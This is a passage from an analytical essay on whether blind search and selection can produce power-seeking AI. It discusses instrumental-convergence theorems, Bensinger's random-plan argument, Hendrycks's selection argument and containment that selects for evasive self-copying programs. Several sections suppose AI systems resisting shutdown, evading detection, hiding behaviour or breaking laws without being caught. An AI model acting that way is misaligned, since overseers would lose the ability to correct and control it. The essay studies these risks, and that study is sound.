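A stronger search follows the utilities more closely, but over the whole orbit it ends in death exactly as often as a single random draw does. The same is true of any rule that responds only to the utilities, because each of the three outcomes receives each utility equally often across the six arrangements. If the search itself produced the tendency to survive, one would expect more searching to produce more survival. In this example, the tendency comes entirely from the number of outcomes of each kind.

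The best reply is that Pac-Man's three outcomes are equally easy to find, while gaining control in the real world usually takes skill. A weak search would almost never find a way to disable a monitoring system, whatever its criterion. A stronger search could find one, just as better exploration can reach the rest of the temple. Strengthening the search can therefore make control more frequent overall, but how much depends on what the environment makes possible.

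### What to count

The theorem's conclusion also depends on whether the rewards are for actions or for final outcomes. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first actions, and all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. Most arrangements of rewards over actions favour a fatal one, but most arrangements over final outcomes favour climbing down, because the player can reach far more outcomes alive than dead. Turner and Tadepalli make this point themselves, and consider retargetability over actions both less worrying and less useful.

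Thorstad turns this into an objection with the Dreamland problem. In the original example, an agent could enter one of two rooms or a single shutdown state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent might, for example, count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in the rooms, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

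Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as practically the same and value them alike. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, so they can't infer that it will avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could make agents safe by telling them about it.

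A defender could reject the conclusion about safety because adding states changes the share of possible goals that favour Dreamland, not the goal of an existing agent. An agent that already wants an apple won't enter Dreamland just because people have added more ways to count sheep. This seems right, but it means the count predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agents developers end up with have goals in roughly the same proportions as in the theorem's count.

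### From counting goals to predicting an agent

Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about which reward functions developers choose, even though developers don't choose them at random. He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the correct moral values among these options would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to do so.

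The natural reply is that developers choose the reward but can't be sure what goal the training instils. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would lead to different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Tarsney adds that if most goals make power useful, then before deploying a new agent, people shouldn't be extremely confident that training has removed its tendency to pursue power. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't justify treating every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, because a goal that training instils by accident will usually be related to the training. Krcah's creatures, for example, still did something related to height when they exploited their scores.

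Thorstad also argues that the theorems prove the wrong thing. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. To support the fear of an AI catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, which is much more than a tendency to keep options open. In response, Tarsney tries to defend only the premise that power is useful for most goals, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe.

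Some of Thorstad's other objections apply more to advanced AI than to search in general. He complains that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. A genetic algorithm has no moral understanding, so this objection doesn't weaken the claim that blind search can produce harmful results.

A 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares does deal with resources directly. It models a universe of separate regions, each made of bits. An agent can use up a bit in one region to gain a unit of energy, then spend that energy to improve a bit in another. If it doesn't care about a region, it will strip that region whenever this helps elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and notes that designers could give a high weight to the region where humans live. The theorem also assumes an agent that maximises utility,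 so it doesn't support the claim that power-seeking can arise without one.

According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has shown that assuming almost nothing about an agent's designers implies only limited tendencies. Agents would tend to preserve their options, preserve their current aims and leave less to chance, but Gallow doesn't find a general tendency to seek power. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with. One can reply that an agent with nobody to stop it would also gain many options. Which effect is larger depends on the situation, and the theorems don't settle it.

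### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow. Most assume that an agent adds up rewards earned at separate times, as in reinforcement learning, and make detailed assumptions about its environment. He instead represents the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and lets the agent value those outcomes in any way.

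In this framework, he proves that power, under several definitions, is useful for most goals. But he also proves that neither power nor any other instrumentally convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In an invented example of this, the six possible outcomes are five fruits and nothing. One option lets the agent choose between a cherry and an apple. The other gives a 60% chance of choosing any of the five fruits and a 40% chance of getting nothing.

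Some agents value just one outcome and are indifferent among the rest. The gamble is better for four of the six possible goals of this kind, since only agents that want the cherry or the apple prefer the sure choice. Other agents dislike one outcome and are equally happy with all the others. Of these six, the agent that dislikes getting nothing prefers the sure choice, and the other five are indifferent. Neither option is better for most goals of both kinds, so we can't say which gives more power without knowing more about what the agent wants.

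The ranking is clearer when one option gives the agent absolute power, because an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every other option, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Few of the evolved programs and circuits had any chance of gaining such power.

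Tarsney's results are less relevant to blind search than Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, because he assumes that his agents maximise expected utility. He doubts an argument that some writers would use to connect such agents to blind search, which is that selection eliminates all other agents because they can end up accepting a series of choices that is certain to lose.

### Selection across many training environments

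A different mathematical approach follows a trait through an actual process of selection, instead of counting possible goals. It starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. If offspring inherit a trait exactly, then one generation changes its average level by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the amount of the trait in each candidate, w is the number of copies that candidate leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if candidates with more of the trait leave more copies.

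Suppose 20% of the programs in a population take extra memory. They leave 1.2 copies on average, while the others leave 0.95, so the overall average is 1. The covariance is 0.04, and the share of programs that take memory rises to 24%. This happens even if the fitness function has no term for memory. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track "hitchhiker" traits, which spread during a language model's later training although the reward doesn't explicitly target them. It notes that Lee Altenberg applied the equation to genetic algorithms in 1995.

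In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a related framework for reinforcement learning (training that strengthens rewarded behaviour). They use it to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and they test it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

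A calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.02. A general strategy works in every environment but starts out a million times rarer than each special trick, which works in only one. With one environment, the general strategy and the trick succeed equally often, so the general strategy stays a million times rarer. With two environments, each trick succeeds in only 500 rounds, and the general strategy is still about 50 times rarer than either trick at the end. With ten, it ends up about 55 times more common than any one trick.

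This is closer to how people build AI systems than the Pac-Man example is. Turner and Tadepalli consider many goals a system might have been given, most of which nobody would choose. Here a single system faces many tasks, all chosen by developers. The prediction also gives search a larger role, since the general strategy wins through repeated selection, not because there are more strategies of its kind.

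Seeking reward isn't the same as seeking power, and it often involves reasoning about what will earn reward. When it does, selection has produced something close to wanting, rather than power-seeking without wanting. Whether training in varied environments favours control depends on what the environments have in common. If most of them let a program edit its own tests, varied training would favour editing tests over tricks that work in only one environment. If none of them do, adding more environments of the same kind won't favour it.

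## The argument that danger lies in the space of plans

Turner and Tadepalli counted the goals that would lead a decision rule to keep its options open. Some writers on AI risk consider plans instead, and argue that most plans for achieving a very hard goal are dangerous, regardless of what produces them. If they are right, the danger doesn't depend on an agent, and a search with no goals of its own should find dangerous plans too. Nobody can list all the plans for a hard goal and check them, so the argument rests mainly on thought experiments.

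### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If someone connects it to a coin and chooses heads, it resets time whenever the coin lands tails, so they see heads. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. With a 99% chance after heads and a 1% chance after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100. The Pump has no mind and makes no plans, and it affects the outcome only by resetting time.

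In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is inside. The Pump doesn't understand English, so the user shows it a photo of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

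So far this is a score exploit, and nothing has gained control of anything. But the Pump also has a Regret Button, which should prevent any result the user hates, because the Pump resets nearly every future in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

Suppose 100 possible futures contain an explosion. In 99 of them the user presses the button, and in the other the user is knocked out and can't. The Pump removes nearly all of the 99, so explosions become about a hundred times rarer, but in almost all that remain, the user is unconscious. A filter can therefore favour outcomes that disable the person who operates it, even if nothing targets that person. Ofria's test had a similar effect on self-copying programs, since the fast copiers that survived were those that stopped copying while it ran.

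However, the Pump starts from the probabilities that physics already gives each future, rather than treating all conceivable futures equally. Yudkowsky adds that if a wish is too unlikely, the time machine will break down first. If a breakdown has a one-in-a-million chance and the wish has a one-in-a-billion chance, a breakdown is a thousand times more likely to end the resetting. If firefighters were the most likely reason for the mother to leave the building, a user who asked only for her to be outside would probably get a rescue, but asking for her to be far from the building makes an explosion much more likely.

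Yudkowsky also mentions a real case in which some biologists expected selection for small populations to make animals limit their own breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism, especially of immature females. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky explains that the story is about how much information it takes to specify human values, and that its example isn't an AI. The story illustrates well how a filter can satisfy a badly chosen criterion in a terrible way, but it gives much less evidence about how often the result would involve power.

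### A plan drawn at random

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, Rob Bensinger says he thinks that carrying out a randomly chosen plan that would achieve an extremely ambitious goal would very probably kill everyone. His example of such a goal is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. He uses "plan" for any sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a state that is hard enough to reach. The plan is drawn from all those that could be written in some formal language and would achieve the goal, with shorter plans more likely to be chosen.

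He gives three reasons. Such a goal is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. Finally, human bodies and the things people need to live are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI. He writes that "the danger is in the cognitive work," not in some special feature of agents. He allows that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

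The second reason shows that control helps, which isn't enough to show that most successful plans involve it. Among successful plans,

odds of control = (odds of control among all plans) × (chance of success with control / chance of success without it)

Suppose plans that involve gaining control carry one thousandth of the total weight before we know which plans succeed. If control makes success 10 times as likely, only about 1% of successful plans involve it, but if control makes success 10,000 times as likely, about 91% do. How much control helps depends on how difficult the goal is. Controlling a country adds almost nothing to the chance of fetching a cup of coffee, but a plan with few resources might almost never produce a new technology far beyond present science. Bensinger doesn't estimate the initial weight of plans that involve control or how much control raises the chance of success.

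He then applies the thought experiment to real systems, expecting current machine learning to produce things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. Training on human writing doesn't reassure him, because a system can learn to predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model needn't resemble a cloud. His expectation about machine learning is a separate claim that could be false even if most successful plans are deadly.

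### Turner's reply

Turner's reply, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, begins with a remark by Zack M. Davis that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans. Turner thinks this conflates two ideas. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals make similar actions useful. Bensinger's idea, for which Turner coined the term *success-conditioned convergence*, is that most plans that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour.

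Instrumental convergence and the claim that most successful plans seize control can each be true without the other. Suppose every goal has 100 plans that would achieve it, and only the most reliable one seizes control. An agent that always picks the most reliable plan will seize control whatever its goal is, so instrumental convergence holds. But a plan drawn uniformly at random from the 100 will seize control only 1% of the time.

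Turner agrees that the world limits what any plan can do. His example is a person in a hallway with a few minutes to spare. One end leads to a room of apples and the other to a room of bananas, and both doors lock behind anyone who goes through. No way of thinking will let the person eat both fruits, but how they think does affect which room they enter.

The world also determines how much a system's chance of success drops when it considers only safe plans. Turner calls this drop the alignment tax. If the best plan of any kind works 90% of the time and the best safe plan works 80% of the time, the tax is 10 percentage points. Whether a system gives up those 10 points depends on how it picks plans. The danger is in the task itself when the task has no safe solution, but it comes entirely from how the system chooses when the tax is zero.

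A claim about which plan an AI will produce has to specify how likely each plan is. Bensinger's rule is that shorter plans are more likely, but Turner points out that this is already an assumption about how an AI finds plans. A system that is averse to lying would end up with different plans.

Turner uses "psychology" for anything that affects how an AI works out its next action. One commenter objected that the word suggests human-like minds, and Turner had no catchy alternative. By this definition, even a genetic algorithm has a psychology, because its rules for picking parents and making changes affect what it finds. Turner therefore leaves open whether power-seeking can arise without the system wanting anything. Turner rejects only the idea that one can predict power-seeking without describing the sampler, the process that picks one plan from all the possible ones.

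A small example shows how much the sampler can matter. Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve some goal, 700 of them seize control of something, and each extra step makes a plan half as likely to be drawn.

| Assumption | Weight of the 700 control plans | Weight of the 300 other plans | Chance of drawing a control plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All plans equally likely | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Control plans are three steps longer | 87.5 | 300 | 23% |
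| Other plans are three steps longer | 700 | 37.5 | 95% |

The same 1,000 plans exist in every row. Two extra steps would be enough to make control the less likely result, at 37%.

It isn't obvious whether dangerous plans are shorter than safe ones. Seizing control takes steps that the task itself might not need, but a plan that leaves everyone unharmed may have to include many precautions, like the exceptions Yudkowsky's user would have had to add to the wish. A plan's length also depends on the language it is written in. If one language has a single command for taking over a computer network and another needs fifty, the same plan will have very different weights in the two.

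### Gas in two containers

One commenter on Turner's article accepted that the sampler matters in principle but thought this didn't answer Bensinger. The commenter compared the situation to two equal containers of gas connected by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door extremely fast could do it, but the commenter thought the best simple explanation of the person's failure was still that very few arrangements of the gas are so uneven.

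The explanation works because there are so many particles. With only 100, about 14% of arrangements have more than 55 on the left. With 10,000, fewer than one arrangement in 10²³ has more than 5,500 on the left. A real container holds vastly more particles than that, so any ordinary way of closing the door will leave close to half of them on each side.

A similarly extreme imbalance among plans would make the sampler matter much less. If 999,999 out of a million successful plans involved seizing control, those plans would have to be 20 steps longer than the rest to make up less than half of the weight. The commenter said Turner needed a better argument than the possibility of some safer distribution, but didn't claim that the imbalance is that large or take a firm position on whether the comparison with gas holds for AI. Turner answered that it was still wrong to blame the space of programs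 instead of the way we draw from it, and that the importance of the choice of distribution depends on the task.

Another weakness of the comparison is that collisions scramble gas particles without regard to which side they are on, whereas developers try to make their systems' plans safe. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has pointed out that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but nobody concludes from this that a new car won't start. Car makers can test whether the engine runs, though, and it is less clear that developers can tell whether an AI's plan for a new technology is safe. If they can't, the car is also a poor comparison.

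Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, give some evidence of how much one sampler can change. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, from successive stages of its training. They used another model to judge whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, such as how to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour.

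After training on example answers, 25% of the model's outputs did. The share rose to 38% after training on preferences between answers, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable solutions, then fell to 12% by the end. The prompts, and therefore the possible answers, stayed the same, so the changes came from the model.

These figures are rough, because one answer changes the share by 1.3 percentage points and a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average. The answers also didn't have to achieve anything difficult, so the experiment doesn't test success-conditioned convergence. It is relevant to a weaker conjecture that Turner considers legitimate, which is that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that pick dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans. In this one small model, longer training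 for success first raised the share and then lowered it.

### How evolution draws its samples

Evolution samples very differently from Bensinger's lottery. It starts with existing organisms and changes them a little, so it never draws from all possible organisms. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mathematics of this process. The review treats each possible genotype, or set of gene variants, as a point on a landscape, where height represents fitness.

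When selection is strong and mutations are rare, a population takes what biologists call an adaptive walk, acquiring one mutation at a time, each of which increases fitness. If five mutations all help regardless of which others are present, the population can acquire them in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. But a mutation's effect often depends on the others, and the population can then get stuck at a genotype that no single mutation improves, even though fitter genotypes exist.

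Suppose a bacterium could poison its rivals if it had one gene for a toxin and another for immunity to it. With invented numbers, the fitness of each type might be:

| Genes | Fitness |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.00 |
| Toxin only | 0.50 |
| Immunity only | 0.98 |
| Both | 1.30 |

An adaptive walk that starts with neither gene never reaches the last row, because the toxin alone poisons its maker and immunity alone uses resources without any benefit. A planner who knew all four numbers would accept the small loss from immunity first, so that the toxin would be worth having later.

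Real populations sometimes cross such valleys. The geneticist Sewall Wright argued in 1932 that migration and genetic drift are crucial to crossing them. Two mutations can also occur together. If each happens once in a million copies, both happen at once about once in a trillion, which is possible in a large population of bacteria. The valley may also disappear if the environment changes. Where rivals already make a toxin, immunity is useful on its own, and a population that has acquired it can then evolve the toxin safely. Evolution can therefore produce a form of control that takes several steps, but selection can't favor the first step because of what it later makes possible.

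Simple counting is a poor guide to what evolution will find. The blog post *Counting arguments and AI* criticises calculations that treat every protein as unrelated to every other. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, and hands and feet have basically the same bones in a slightly different arrangement. Even if nearly all random proteins were useless, evolution could still find a good one by modifying one that already works.

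A different kind of counting, however, does help to predict evolution. Some phenotypes, the physical forms that selection acts on, can be produced by many more genotypes than others. *The arrival of the frequent* (2014) combines theory with simulations, including a model of how RNA molecules fold, to argue that this bias can steer populations to local fitness peaks. Suppose 10,000 of the sequences within reach produce one shape, and only 10 produce a fitter one. Random mutation will then produce the first shape about 1,000 times as often, and the population may settle on it before the fitter shape appears.

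This partly supports the commenter who compared plans to gas, since the make-up of the set explains much about the outcome. But the outcome depends on how many nearby genotypes produce each form. A control-seeking form that only a few distant genotypes can produce will rarely appear, even if it would be the most successful.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski separates two kinds of optimisation. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and keeps the good ones. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer towards its target as it flies and can't go back to try another path. "Control" here means steering, not taking power.

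A genetic algorithm is a clear case of selection, because its engineer cares only about the best candidate at the end. Demski also counts natural selection as selection, although its trials are real lives and the environment changes during them. A chess program combines selection with control. It is a control process because it has to play each game well, but it chooses each move by examining many possible moves. Demski notes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

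A planning controller searches in a model of the world, whereas evolution searches in the world itself. A chess program can calculate that giving up its queen leads to checkmate three moves later before it makes the move. If evolution tried each sacrifice separately and kept only those that immediately improved the position, it would discard this one.

Evolution can still produce behaviour that benefits an organism much later, if the delay falls within the life cycle that selection acts on, as it does when *Toxoplasma* changes a mouse's behaviour. So the lack of foresight applies much more to the steps by which a trait evolves than to the steps within the resulting behaviour.

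If a blind search reached a loophole through small improvements, a planner with a good enough model of the same set-up could probably find it too, but only if the model includes the loophole. An engineer's standard circuit simulator, for example, would have missed the evolved radio because it doesn't simulate the computers next to the circuit board.

A planner could also find strategies that evolution misses. In the toxin example, an evolving population might never poison its rivals, but a planner would need to reason only two steps ahead to find that strategy. People watching an evolving population might also see a behaviour partly developed before it works, whereas a planner can do all its trial and error in its model and then act once.

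Foresight can also favour restraint. The bacterial cheaters that made no enzymes kept spreading until most of the populations collapsed. A planner that cared about the long run could foresee the collapse and keep making enzymes. It might also foresee that people would shut it down if they caught it taking resources. It could respond by not taking them or by hiding what it was doing, and the evidence from evolution doesn't show which it would do.

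Frequencies also don't carry over from evolution to planning. The share of evolved organisms that disable their rivals depends on which genotypes lie close together and on the rewards for copying, while the share of plans that do so depends on what the planner can think of and how it ranks the results.

A commenter on *Against Instrumental Convergence* says that instrumental convergence applies to roughly anything that reasons backwards from a result to the steps that would produce it. Evolution never does this, so if the commenter is right, the mitochondria in bread mould and the t haplotype in mice are not examples of instrumental convergence, even though they take over much as a planner might. Arbital's definition would also exclude them, because it is about which plan a capable agent would pick.

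### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 theorem about resources, doubts that an AI can solve long, difficult tasks without wanting things. In what he calls a behaviourist sense, an AI wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. To adapt an example from Yudkowsky, we wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to fit if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

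Soares argues that long real-world tasks always bring surprises, so a system that gives up or changes direction at each surprise won't finish. To succeed reliably, it has to keep returning to some target. The target doesn't have to be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, but it did so through desires for things such as good food and the admiration of friends, and later humans invented birth control.

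Any thought experiment that tries to leave the agent out has the problem that the plan itself may contain one. Suppose a task involves 20 surprises, each of which could go two ways. A plan with a separate response to every combination would need 2²⁰ branches, or about a million. A much shorter plan would include an agent that observes what happens and decides what to do next. Bensinger's lottery favours short plans, so many of the plans it draws for a hard goal would probably contain an agent, even though no agent chose those plans.

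*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by Veedrac, shows how this might happen. Someone asks a language model with no wants or memory for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by the next day. It suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, has the model write code for each idea, and runs all the code.

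The user doesn't run the program the model suggests. In an alternative ending, the program runs, and copies of it spread through the local computers, rewriting themselves until one branch becomes better organised and shuts down the others. Veedrac argues that the model suggested the program because it was good at finding effective answers, and an agent is an effective way to get paperclips, not because it wanted to create an agent.

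The story is fiction, and the disaster happens only if a person runs code that nobody has checked and a long series of the model's programs work without anyone correcting them. But it describes a way for a search without wants to produce something that behaves as if it had them.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that a system can be good at finding the action that leads to the most X without wanting X in any worrying sense. Asked about Y instead, it will do just as well. People can then choose what it aims at by changing the question, while the usual arguments for AI risk assume that they can't. Christiano thought Soares was switching between two meanings of "want". Another critic noted that a chess program makes excellent long plans but does nothing to stop someone who tips over the board. Soares can answer that the program overcomes every obstacle on the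 board, and that a system built for tasks in the wider world would have to handle obstacles there too.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "wanting", which in Soares's sense doesn't require an internal state that represents a goal. A population of bacteria that evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another would come close to wanting to survive in this sense, although nothing in it represents survival. His argument is therefore compatible with power-seeking that involves no internal goal.

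It does suggest where to look for such cases. Thompson's circuit tells two tones apart without wanting anything in either sense, but it finishes within a fraction of a second and meets no obstacles. If Soares is right, searches for solutions to longer and less predictable tasks will increasingly find things that pursue a target, and it will be harder to tell whether the search or the pursuit explains any power they gain.

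## The dispute over carrying the evolutionary cases across to AI

Soares and Christiano argued about what a single system might do. Other writers on AI risk look at populations of AI systems, in which people copy and improve some systems and abandon others. If that process is natural selection, what biologists know about parasites, weeds and viruses might apply to AI directly rather than only by analogy.

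### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety started most of this debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper first argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They will differ in their goals, knowledge and planning ability. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers customise existing systems and reuse designs and training data. Some systems will also spread more than others, perhaps because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to get rid of. Exact copying isn't necessary. Web browsers, for example, evolved in this sense when users left Internet Explorer for Chrome and Microsoft later built its own browser on the same technology.

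Hendrycks argues that competition selects among AI agents. He expects companies and armies that let AI make decisions to beat those that don't, and he expects them to adopt whichever agents perform best. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so it will generally do better. Similarly, a system that a company's daily operations depend on will probably outlast one that is easy to switch off.

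The last premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend this. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of all cub deaths. Evolution sometimes favours helping others, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would protect people, because an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from exchanging favours with us. It would also have no reason to help us under Hamilton's rule, because we carry almost none of the same information. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

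The step to this last premise is the weakest. The first two premises establish that some systems will spread more than others and that competition will determine which, but not what those systems will be like. Suppose 10% of AI systems resist being switched off. If customers keep the resistant systems because removing them is a nuisance, those systems might leave 1.5 successors each while the others leave 1, and their share would rise to about 14%. If developers instead notice the resistance and discard half of the resistant systems, those systems would leave an average of 0.5 successors each and their share would fall to about 5%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. Hendrycks therefore also needs to show that the people who choose AI systems will reward selfish ones more than they punish them.

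Hendrycks offers some evidence that competition has already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, but developers have since moved to deep learning, which performs better and is much harder to understand. This is a real loss of control, though a system that is hard to understand needn't be selfish in the way a lion is. Hendrycks's appendix uses "selfish" so broadly that it includes an AI that leaves people jobless by automating their work, even if the AI doesn't know what a human is. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish systems will spread, but that conclusion then tells us less about whether they will try to take control.

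Hendrycks himself separates selfishness from power-seeking. Elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where they have no predators, and an agent that hoards resources may lose to one that uses them to produce offspring. He also expects an AI obsessed with making paperclips to do badly against rivals without that obsession. He predicts "fitness convergence" rather than instrumental convergence: AI systems that can edit their own values come to value their own spread above everything else, because rivals outcompete those that don't. His argument therefore predicts power-seeking only where power helps an AI spread.

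### Domestication and ferality

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them too weak to predict selfishness. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately traits are copied, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Growing empires are a marginal case because they compete but don't clearly reproduce.

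AI development differs from the central evolutionary cases in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers make large changes based on partial understanding, while evolution in nature mostly works through small changes. The most important difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that people decide which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. People bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of offspring, so dog breeding also counts as natural selection under Lewontin's definition, yet it produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses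 the broad one to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, but his prediction of selfishness relies on what happens when selection is blind.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this. In his appendix, he argues that people who select AI systems often have little choice, because they have to stay competitive. If they choose the most competitive system, he thinks, one can just as well call the result natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the selection criterion matters, whatever the process is called. Flying, for example, has become much safer even as airlines have competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

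These examples show that competition can reward safety. But plane crashes are conspicuous and harm the airline's own customers. If an AI agent breaks the law without getting caught, its owner may never find out, or may be glad of the profit. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that its engineers understand it less well. They answer the second point by noting that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history. Bred crops sometimes turned poisonous, as potatoes often did, but that didn't make the breeders' selection blind.

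Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich argue only that selfishness and a drive to dominate won't emerge by default while people control which systems get copied. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger.

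They don't think a self-improving AI would necessarily be feral in this sense, because it could plan its successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Its plans could still be dangerous, but the evolutionary argument would not cover that danger.

### Breeders, ecosystems and imperfect containment

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. The paper discusses AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, such as an ordinary genetic algorithm, people set the selection criterion and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, such as Tierra, the criterion arises from an open environment.

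They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that an organism needn't be clever to manipulate another, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals. It also argues that people and AI systems depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system will eventually divert resources that people need. The yeast experiments involve the same link between copying and resources. That link applies to AI systems that have to obtain the computers and electricity for their own copies, but not to systems that a company copies on its own machines.

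Their most distinctive argument is that imperfect containment selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose self-copying programs have spread across many computers, and one in a million can partly evade detection. A security sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the evaders, and the survivors then multiply back to the original population size. Each sweep makes evaders 50 times more common relative to ordinary programs, so after four sweeps they are about 86% of the population. A weaker sweep selects less strongly for evasion. If each sweep deleted half of the ordinary programs and a quarter of the evaders, evaders would become the majority only after 35 sweeps.

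Ofria's self-copying programs are a small example, since the rule against faster copying favoured programs that hid their speed. But containment doesn't have to be perfect to work. People eradicated smallpox, for example, without vaccinating everyone. If only 1,000 programs existed, there would be about a 0.1% chance that any was an evader. The first sweep would leave about ten programs, and a second soon afterwards would probably delete those. The danger is much greater when the population is already large or has time to recover between sweeps.

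AI systems might also evolve faster than organisms because they can pass on improvements they acquire during use. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another possibility from the PNAS paper, in which a language model works out what it needs to survive and copy itself, then finds the code and adds it. Bacteria do something similar when they take up resistance genes from other lineages, but they can't predict which genes will help. A system that could predict this might accept a change that was useless or harmful at first, and so cross a fitness valley of the kind that often blocks a population evolving one mutation at a time. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that people keep complete central control over how AI systems are copied.

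### The exchange in 2026

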